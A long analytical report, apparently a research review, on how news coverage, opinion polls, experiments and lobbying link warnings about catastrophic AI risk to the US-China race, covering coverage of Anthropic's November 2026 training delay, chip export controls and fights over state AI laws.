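| CSET, *Contending Frames* | Killer Robots | AI Competition |
| Nguyen and Hekman | How two newspapers portray risks and conflicts | How they portray the contest between America and China |
| Allaham and colleagues | Six kinds of risk, one of them existential | No category of its own |
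| Piper and Pearman | Cautionary morals | "Competitiveness" as a moral |
| Anthis and colleagues | Arguments for slowing down | Arguments for speeding up |

None of these studies gives, among its main findings, the share of articles that present AI as both a catastrophe and a race. Even that figure would not be enough to measure the danger-and-race story, because a reporter might mention extinction in one paragraph and Chinese chips in another without connecting them. A researcher would also have to record whether the writer or anyone quoted gives the danger as a reason to compete.

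### How a story makes the connection

The simplest way for a news story to join danger to competition is to quote one person on both. The head of an AI company is a valuable source on the danger because he has seen systems that outsiders have not, but he is also a competitor with an interest in what the public concludes. In his November essay, Amodei addressed both competition and danger within two sentences. He wrote that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first, and then that the industry had to slow down at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey".

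Relying on executives as witnesses also limits which warnings readers hear. Amodei holds that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz argues that he "has to take this position" because no other would justify Anthropic's strategy. Someone who concluded that the danger was unmanageable would probably not be running an AI company. This matters because executives get so much of the attention. CSET's *Contending Frames* found that articles using any of its four frames mentioned political leaders and the heads of technology companies most often, and prominent academics and computer scientists less.

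A warning can also lead straight to a question about China, as it did in Musk's conversation with two members of Congress in 2023. The question is reasonable, but people often ask it as though the answer were obvious. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a "common intuition" that China would keep advancing at about the same rate until it took the lead, and gives reasons to doubt it. An interviewer who asks "what about China?" and moves on leaves that intuition unchallenged. Bauschard suggests better questions. In which capabilities would a country lead, by how much and for how long? How would a slightly better model lead to military domination? And if AI became powerful enough to matter more than factories, energy and allies, why assume that the United States would still control it?

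The order in which China's roles appear also matters. An NDTV Profit explainer on Amodei's plan first mentions China as a country that governments should coordinate with, and only much later as a rival that America must stay ahead of. A reader who read those points in reverse order might take the negotiations for a concession to an enemy.

Interviews can easily join danger to competition, because a guest can talk about extinction and competitors within a few minutes. A journalist who later quotes one line may leave out the question that prompted it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told "The Axios Show" that "there is no path forward without regulation". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) includes the line in a list of companies asking for limits, without the question he was answering. He may have been warning that unregulated AI is dangerous,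 or advising the industry on how to keep going.

A rival's latest success can explain why the matter is urgent, but it doesn't determine what anyone should do. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an item on a small website, contrasts Anthropic's delay with Google's progress. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and its employee Logan Kilpatrick had spoken of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Someone who fears self-improving AI could take this as a reason for a law that covers every company, while someone who mainly wants to win could take it as proof that Anthropic was foolish to wait.

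Such a story can easily leave out people who would stop altogether, because they aren't building a model or competing with anyone. Without them, the choice seems to be between slowing down a little and racing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, describes the view of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, and then go as slowly as it could without losing. So at least some people who want a pause have thought about China, and a reporter who quoted them would have a different answer to the usual question.

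### Coverage of 30 November 2026

The two proposals of 30 November, Amodei's for a law and OpenAI's for limits on superintelligence, gave reporters plenty of material on both danger and competition. Most put danger or restraint in the headline. Barbara Ortutay's Associated Press report appeared on ABC News as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Lotz (2026) led with the same decision at Axios, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The Business Times ran Bloomberg's report under a headline that began with "Beyond our control", words from OpenAI's essay. Business Standard, in India, used a question as its headline, *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Constantin's (2026) headline, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, makes the delay sound more like a late product by using the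 word "slips". None of these headlines mentions China or a race.

The stories differ more in their text than in their headlines. Bloomberg's story has a close Chinese counterpart, *人类可能控制不住AI了，两大巨头接连发出警告* (2026), on the Phoenix news portal (凤凰网), whose headline warns that humans may be unable to control AI. The table compares the Phoenix article with four of the American reports, including the column by VandeHei and Allen.

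| Story | Where competition comes in | Where China comes in | Voices besides Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, on ABC News | Near the end, to explain why six weeks is a long delay | "Authoritarian states" in the fourth paragraph; Chinese models near the end | METR's researchers; unnamed watchdogs |
| Bloomberg, in The Business Times | In the second half, for the same reason | Near the end, with export controls | Unnamed sources on encryption, through Reuters |
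| Lotz | In the first half, as a cost of slowing down | Nowhere | Employees, through earlier Axios reporting |
| VandeHei and Allen | Near the start, as the cause of the danger | Nowhere | Demis Hassabis, Suleyman, David Sacks and unnamed employees |
| 凤凰网 | In the second half, as in Bloomberg's report | Nowhere | The same unnamed sources |

Reporters covered different parts of Amodei's remarks about competition. He had compared Anthropic's delay with both the gap between American companies and their lead over Chinese models, which he said seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Ortutay reported both comparisons. Bloomberg quoted only the one between American companies, so its report presents the delay as a disadvantage in a domestic race. China then appears as the target of the three export bills. Bloomberg does not explain that Amodei's slowdown depends on an American lead, so readers have to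 work out why someone so worried about safety wants to keep chips from China.

The article on the Phoenix portal omits even that clue. Bloomberg reports the proposed ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, which the Chinese article describes as a ban on selling them to "relevant markets". It describes the rules on chip-making equipment as limits on sales abroad. The writer may only have wanted to avoid a sensitive subject, but this wording removes the contest between the two countries and leaves Chinese readers with a story about American companies that fear their own technology.

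All five stories focused on the warnings and proposed limits in Altman and Brockman's essay and left out some of OpenAI's case for competition. Altman and Brockman wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and that developers must go on competing "commercially and nationally" while agreeing on standards for superintelligence. They also wrote that countries had a growing stake in having the most capable systems. OpenAI therefore seems more frightened and less competitive in the coverage than in its own words.

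VandeHei and Allen went furthest in this direction. They headed their column "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" and wrote that the companies do not trust themselves, or one another, in an "open, unregulated race". That is a fair reading of Amodei's wish for a government that could block particular models, but they left out that he rejected a general stop in the same essay, partly because of authoritarian states. A reader could think he wanted to be stopped, when he wanted to be slowed down along with everyone else. They gave more room to dissent than most. They quoted Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, who called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. They also reported that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely, but didn't explain why.

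In Ortutay's report, the danger frame and the race frame reinforce each other. She begins with the delay and the reasons for it, then quotes Amodei refusing to pause, because of authoritarian states, but insisting on slowing down. Near the end, she explains that losing six weeks is a real sacrifice because competitors are so close. The danger gives Amodei a respectable reason to lose time, and the closeness of the race makes his warning more believable, since he seems to be sacrificing something to act on it. The race also limits how much people can expect him to slow down. Together, the frames support a modest delay.

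Ortutay also gives readers some ways to judge him. She reports that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock-market debut 11 days earlier, and that its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay. Those figures show that he has a company to promote. She also cites METR, a testing organisation that had examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR's researchers estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI. METR is not wholly independent, because Anthropic invited it in, but it isn't competing in the AI race.

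Her treatment of a pause is less balanced. Amodei is the only person she quotes by name, and he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. She mentions "watchdogs" who have urged the industry to slow down for years, but she doesn't name them or give their arguments. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, a local station's reworking of her report, keeps Amodei's quotation and adds a list of six recent events, including break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The list gives readers evidence of the danger beyond Amodei's word and shows that his American rivals have had accidents much like his own company's.

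A Freedom Bunker item presents both frames but gives more weight to the race. Its headline comes from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who called Amodei's proposal "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. His complaint is about power. He thinks Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that large companies would end up writing the rules. The item then explains that Amodei fears AI that builds its own successors and wants Congress to legislate a speed limit, adding sarcastically, "which we're sure China will do too".

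The joke depends on readers assuming that China would not slow down, and the writer offers no evidence for that. The writer also does not argue that self-improving AI is safe. If anything, the sarcasm implies that it might get out of hand in China. The expectation that China would keep going is enough to make American caution look naive, however serious the danger is. Leavy had drawn the same contrast in a September headline that called Amodei's plan "a gift to China".

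Ortutay and the writer on Freedom Bunker both mention Chinese competition, but only the Freedom Bunker writer treats it as a reason to dismiss the slowdown. That writer mentions China in a single clause and never argues how long America could safely wait. Ortutay uses the competition to explain why Amodei won't stop and why even a short delay has a downside.

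## How the public responds to warnings and race appeals

A news story that both warns of AI catastrophe and urges America to win the race could leave a reader wanting the country to slow down or to hurry. Researchers could test this by showing some people a warning, some a race appeal and others both, then asking what they want done. Several experiments have tested parts of this. Pollsters have asked about the choice more directly, and their results suggest that most Americans worry about AI and want to stay ahead of China, but would still rather go slower.

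### Experiments with warnings and race appeals

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by a research group then at Oxford, describes an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people read nothing more. Others read one of three short news articles:

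- an argument for investing heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official
- a warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk
- the same warning, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people

All respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

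Only the article that quoted Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27% in GovAI's figures. The argument for staying ahead hardly changed anyone's mind, perhaps because everyone had just read that a race was beginning. Oddly, the article that quoted Hawking had no clear effect, but with three articles and two statements, one result could stand out by chance. The articles also warned of a war caused by the race rather than of AI itself, which gave readers a reason not to race.

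Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested warnings about AI itself. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second. Participants saw five headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

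The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

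Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Their headlines did not pit America against China, and their reported results cover what AI can do, how likely that is and how much it would matter, but not how fast anyone should build it. Someone who has become slightly more afraid of AI might want to pause its development, or might want a Manhattan Project to speed it up.

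Fear may also fail to make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Of six themes, jobs ranked highest and existential risk lowest. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI, so they had no motive to play down the danger. But their method only ranks messages against one another, and they didn't test messages about competition with China.

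A race appeal did moderately well in a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has opposed federal limits on state AI laws. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters a statement by the White House adviser David Sacks without naming him. In it, Sacks wanted to "do everything we can to help our companies win", partly by removing red tape. Of the voters surveyed, 35% agreed, 21% disagreed and 44% did neither. An unattributed statement by Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment got 60% agreement. Sacks's statement combined winning with deregulation, so the result doesn't show which one voters liked.

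### The experiment that would settle it

A two-by-two experiment would separate the effects of the two messages. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about the danger of AI, the race to build it, both or neither, and then ask whether America should build AI faster. The table shows two possible results, with invented figures for the share of people who want to go faster.

| What people read | Danger becomes a reason to hurry | Danger remains a reason for caution |
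|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| Danger only | 12% | 12% |
| Race only | 35% | 35% |
| Both | 40% | 28% |

In both columns, people who read both messages support speed more than people who read neither, so that comparison can't show whether joining danger to competition turns concern into support for acceleration. The useful comparison is between people who read both and people who read only about the race. In the middle column, adding the danger message to the race appeal raises support for speed from 35% to 40%, although the danger message alone lowers it. In the right-hand column, the danger message lowers support with or without the race appeal, but the race appeal has the larger effect.

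An experiment with 4,000 people, 1,000 in each group, would barely be large enough to detect the five-point rise, because the margin of error on the useful comparison would be about four percentage points. The group that reads neither message would also have to skip GovAI's opening line about an arms race. The experiment would benefit from another group that reads the whole argument, including its conclusion that America should build first, because people may not draw that conclusion from two separate facts.

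Even a good experiment of this kind would measure only the effect of one article. Most participants would already have encountered both messages many times, so one more article might change their views little even if years of coverage had changed them a lot. Researchers could partly address this by sending people articles for several months and questioning them again later.

### Polls that make people choose

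Some polls show which trade-offs people would accept, though they can't show how a message affected anyone. Vigers and Lall describe the best known, a 2025 Gallup survey, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Gallup conducted it with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to keep America ahead in technology. The AI Policy Institute, which favours slower development, commissioned two earlier polls, covered in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* and by TIME. The Axios Harris poll, reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), asked about businesses rather than the government. Change Research, a polling company, surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and Swartz (2026) describes the results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

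| Poll | The choice, in paraphrase | China named | Caution | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 (Vox) | Slow AI development down, or speed it up | No | 72% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 (TIME) | Safety restrictions, or outpacing China | Yes | 50% | 23% |
| Gallup and SCSP, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | No | 80% | 9% |
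| Axios Harris, 2025 (The Daily Beast) | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or move fast and risk mistakes | No | 77% | 23% |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Stricter rules even if America may lose its lead to China, or not | Yes | Majority | Minority |

Naming China seems to make caution less popular. Between the AI Policy Institute's two polls, caution's lead over speed shrank from 64 points to 27. But the polls were a year apart and offered different options, so the whole drop can't be attributed to naming China. A pollster could easily test the effect by asking two random halves of a sample the same question and mentioning China to only one half. Caution was still more popular than speed in both polls that named China.

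Gallup's question made caution easy to choose. It paired AI safety with data security, which hardly anyone opposes, and did not specify which rules would stay or how much slower development would be. But Gallup's partner exists to promote American competitiveness, so it had no obvious interest in a cautious answer. In the same survey, 79% called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep the rules even if AI developed more slowly. At least 59% therefore gave both answers.

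For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults arguments from both sides before they decided. One question was about a treaty to ban weapons that use AI to fire on targets without human control. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including that restraint could give enemies the upper hand. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments for it convincing, including the risk that such weapons would get out of control. In the end, 74% favoured the treaty, down from 81% in 2024.

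Many of these people must have found a race argument persuasive and chosen restraint anyway. This is some evidence that hearing both messages does not make people favour speed. But everyone heard every argument, so we can't tell what they would have chosen after hearing only one side. People may also feel differently about weapons than about AI in general.

### Wanting to lead and wanting to slow down

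Americans can seem eager to win an AI race when pollsters don't ask what they would give up for it. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND took this as a "resounding yes" on whether the public agrees that America must win, but did not ask whether winning mattered more than safety.

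In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, Americans rated the importance of several government goals separately. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Overall, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats thought it was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Republicans also cared more than Democrats about competing with China.

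In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults that month, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Respondents generally wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. These views are compatible if America is far enough ahead to slow down and keep its lead, as Amodei believes. People may also want both things without having thought about how to get them. Pollsters could usefully ask them what they would do if slowing down meant losing the lead.

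Americans also seem to resist the step from "someone will build it anyway" to "so we should build it". In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a majority expected superhuman AI to arrive, yet just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. But a poll a year later, shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, had a similar result. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

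*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it. This correlation doesn't show that warnings cause people to support regulation. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, though Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise a policy that their government favours.

### Why officials may respond differently

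The preferences people report in polls may have little effect on how they vote. In a 2025 Seismic survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy. Politicians may therefore not act cautiously even when voters prefer caution by a wide margin.

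Toscano and Stone tried to measure how a candidate's position on AI affects votes. They described a candidate to each person, randomly varying the party and the position, and asked whether the position made the person more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Candidates of both parties gained from promising to hold AI companies liable for harm to children, but Toscano and Stone advise taking reported changes of vote "with a grain of salt". Protecting children is also much easier to win support for than slowing the race with China, which no candidate in the study proposed.

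Race appeals seem to work better on officials than on the public. Samm Sacks, a New America fellow, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican calling the contest with China an "arms race", and argues that such talk has led American lawmakers to give up regulation. The paper describes a similar pattern in Beijing.

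Officials may respond to race appeals differently from people answering a poll, who have no opponent to fall behind. Officials are closer to being competitors themselves and may expect to take the blame if China wins. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a game in which each repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Their unsafe choices depended not only on their willingness to take risks but also on how they had started, what their opponent did and whether they feared falling behind.

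## How the story has been used in lobbying and law

Lobbyists have good reason to talk about China if doing so sways the officials who write the rules. *When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu drew on the study for an article in Transformer, which Hashim edits. The study's cases suggest that people who feared what AI might become helped to restrict China, while people who wanted fewer rules at home used the idea of a race but mostly left out the warnings of danger.

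### The chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Earlier restrictions had targeted particular companies, but the new rules targeted the computing power behind frontier AI, which *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls a "decisive shift". The administration closed loopholes in October 2023 and December 2024. Early in 2025 it required more countries to apply for licences to import American AI chips, to reduce smuggling, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

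Some of the people behind the controls had a background in catastrophic AI risk. Liu, citing a report in WIRED, traces the key work to a few people who overlapped at Georgetown's CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers. CSET received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Liu discloses that Open Philanthropy, since renamed, is Transformer's main funder, so this account does not come from a source hostile to the foundation.

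These backgrounds don't show why the government acted. The controls came a month before ChatGPT's release, and Liu dates senior officials' alarm about AGI to after that release. Fear of a Chinese AGI may therefore better explain why the administration kept tightening the controls than why it first imposed them. In public, the Commerce Department gave a military reason. In the title of its December 2024 announcement, it described the aim as restricting China's ability to make advanced chips "for military applications".

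Officials were franker in private. Axios' reporters, whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length, wrote in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials talked about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but that every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Extinction was not among the worries they listed. Fear of AGI in Chinese hands seems to have driven these officials more than fear of AGI itself.

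Chhabra now heads national security at Anthropic, and he still argues for the controls in those terms. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chip-making tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. He wanted America to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A government would want a large lead whether or not it intended to slow down later.

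The Trump administration is a rough test of whether beliefs about AGI mattered. It talked about the race at least as much as its predecessor, but several of its officials did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". His colleague David Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology, and preferred that China run its AI on American chips rather than learn to make its own. In December 2025, the month of Chhabra's testimony, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

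So officials used the same race to justify both restricting chips and selling them. One thing that changed in between was the belief that whoever reached AGI first would win for good. Without that belief, selling chips to a rival looks more like ordinary trade policy. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sales for months, and his company stood to earn a great deal from them, so the change in belief may have been more an excuse for the sales than their cause. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip restrictions as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently either.

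Congress moved back towards chip restrictions in November 2026, for reasons that had little to do with AGI. The New York Times had reported that American intelligence officials considered a woman close to Huang to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it. House leaders of both parties then backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Amodei supports such restrictions as part of a plan to slow down, but lawmakers can also vote for them solely out of anger about spying.

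### Arguments against rules at home

Technology companies were using China to argue against regulation before many politicians had heard of AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. His notes for the hearing also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Companies can make this argument about any product that China also makes, and it does not involve catastrophe.

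The campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was similar. Liu calls the bill the first American proposal to require companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Its supporters talked about catastrophe. In response, Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives, and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

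Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The people who had warned about China got the outcome they wanted, but it is hard to credit their warning, since Newsom gave a different reason. He also agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed the state's present, lighter law on catastrophic risks.

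In March 2025 companies told the White House what they wanted from its coming AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times, and Liu found a mention in every policy proposal. OpenAI gave beating China as the reason to build data centres faster, to use more AI in government and to let developers train models on copyrighted material. It also argued that state laws could harm national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Two years earlier OpenAI's leaders had publicly discussed the existential risk of superintelligence.

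Google also asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic used some of the same language in its submission, supporting American "dominance" and calling for the removal of barriers to rapid deployment, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 article by the law professor Gilad Abiri. But Anthropic also asked the government to build "robust capabilities" for assessing powerful AI systems. A company that warns of AI's dangers has a reason to ask for some oversight, even when it also talks about China. This is only one example, though, and government testing is a milder request than binding rules.

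Trump's administration published the plan in July 2025, and much of it resembled OpenAI's list. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, speeding up permits for AI infrastructure, discouraging state regulation and buying more AI for the government, above all for the armed forces. It also proposed removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk. The resemblance doesn't prove that OpenAI's submission had much effect. Trump had already ordered officials in January to change policies that might hold AI back, and some of his advisers came from the industry. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, which sells AI services to the military.

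The plan also addressed danger, and included instructions for federal agencies to test frontier models for national security risks. Some officials have discussed the danger openly before choosing speed. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's worry that if America paused for safety, its people might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They also quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who ordered the military to adopt AI quickly and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match what people want.

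Hegseth's sentence is close to the danger-and-race story. But for Altman in 2015, the danger was part of the reason to build first, while Hegseth accepts it as a risk of going fast because he judges the risk of going slowly to be greater. If Hegseth became worried enough about alignment, he would have to slow down, whereas someone who tells the full story could take the same worry as a reason to speed up.

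### The fight over state laws

The race argument failed most clearly in the fight over state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in a large budget bill. Advertisements for the ban said that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, also ran advertisements about the race with China, and its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead.

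The ban's supporters cut it to five years and applied it only to states that wanted federal broadband grants. The Senate still rejected it in July, 99 to 1. Opponents did not need to argue about extinction to defeat the race argument. Many were concerned about children's safety and copyright, according to *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

Republican leaders considered reviving the ban through the defence bill that autumn. In December, Trump signed an executive order against "onerous" state laws. The order told the Justice Department to challenge them and other agencies to consider withholding grants. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that he presented a single national framework as a way to keep pace with China. Republicans such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida still objected. The Justice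 Department set up a task force to bring the challenges in January 2026, but several of the order's other steps had stalled by spring, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

The race argument alone had not won over Congress, so by June 2026 supporters of a federal override of state AI laws were also offering safety rules. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would stop states from regulating how companies build AI for three years. In exchange, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and admit independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from causes that include a model helping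 to make a weapon of mass destruction or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The industry also tried to change who sat in Congress. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own.

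In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, won a seat in the House. These results are weak evidence of how voters view catastrophe, because people who dislike data centres may be thinking about their electricity bills, and many other issues affect a midterm election. Still, the new Congress was no more favourable to deregulation, despite a great deal of spending and a message about China.

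### Whether each side's race talk excuses the other's light rules

Abiri calls the deregulatory argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off regulating AI until it has secured its lead, or in his words, "win first, tidy up later". He argues that each government uses the other's rush to build AI as a reason to drop its own safeguards, which leaves both less safe. His article's title plays on mutually assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers deter each other because neither would survive a war.

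The belief makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri disputes all three, and his best evidence concerns the first. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the top American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. America had few binding federal rules on AI at the time, so regulation can hardly explain why its lead shrank.

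However, a gap in users' preferences may understate a gap in harder tasks, and defenders of speed could reply that a small lead makes every month more valuable. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if even one year of superiority brought decisive benefits. His case, like the story he opposes, therefore depends on whether a short lead could become permanent.

If deregulation is mutual, one would expect each government to loosen its rules after the other does, and to give that as a reason. On the American side, officials have cited competition with China when arguing for looser rules. When Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". In the Senate, Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. But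 China already had binding rules on generative AI, which fits poorly with both arguments.

The Chinese half of Abiri's argument is much weaker. The main example is a set of rules from July 2023 on AI services that generate text and images. Officials dropped a blanket requirement for licences in advance and softened an unrealistic demand that everything the systems produced be true. Reuters called the result "far less onerous" than the draft. But officials kept the registration and security checks and the duty to respect "core socialist values". Abiri admits that this easing was narrow and that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because its officials deliberate in secret.

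The order of events also counts against his argument. Beijing softened its draft a few months before Biden issued his order on AI safety, so it was not responding to American deregulation. After the United States did deregulate in 2025, China promised stricter checks in its next Five-Year Plan. Chinese officials may well have softened their rules in 2023 for fear of falling behind, but they can have that fear whatever the United States does with its own regulations.

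Abiri is more convincing about international agreements, where each government is plainly wary of limits on itself. American officials have preferred chip controls and pacts with allies to strict global limits, and argue that authoritarian governments would ignore such limits. Chinese officials oppose any framework that might contain their country's progress. Abiri reads the declaration that governments signed at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, as making only one binding commitment, to meet again.

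### Rules that came despite the race

Concern about danger has sometimes led even an administration committed to winning the AI race to make rules. In early 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that officials considered making companies get clearance before releasing such models. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the way the government reviews new drugs. Trump signed a milder executive order on 2 June, which asked companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners and ruled out mandatory licences. In the same order Trump credited America's success in AI to its refusal to overregulate.

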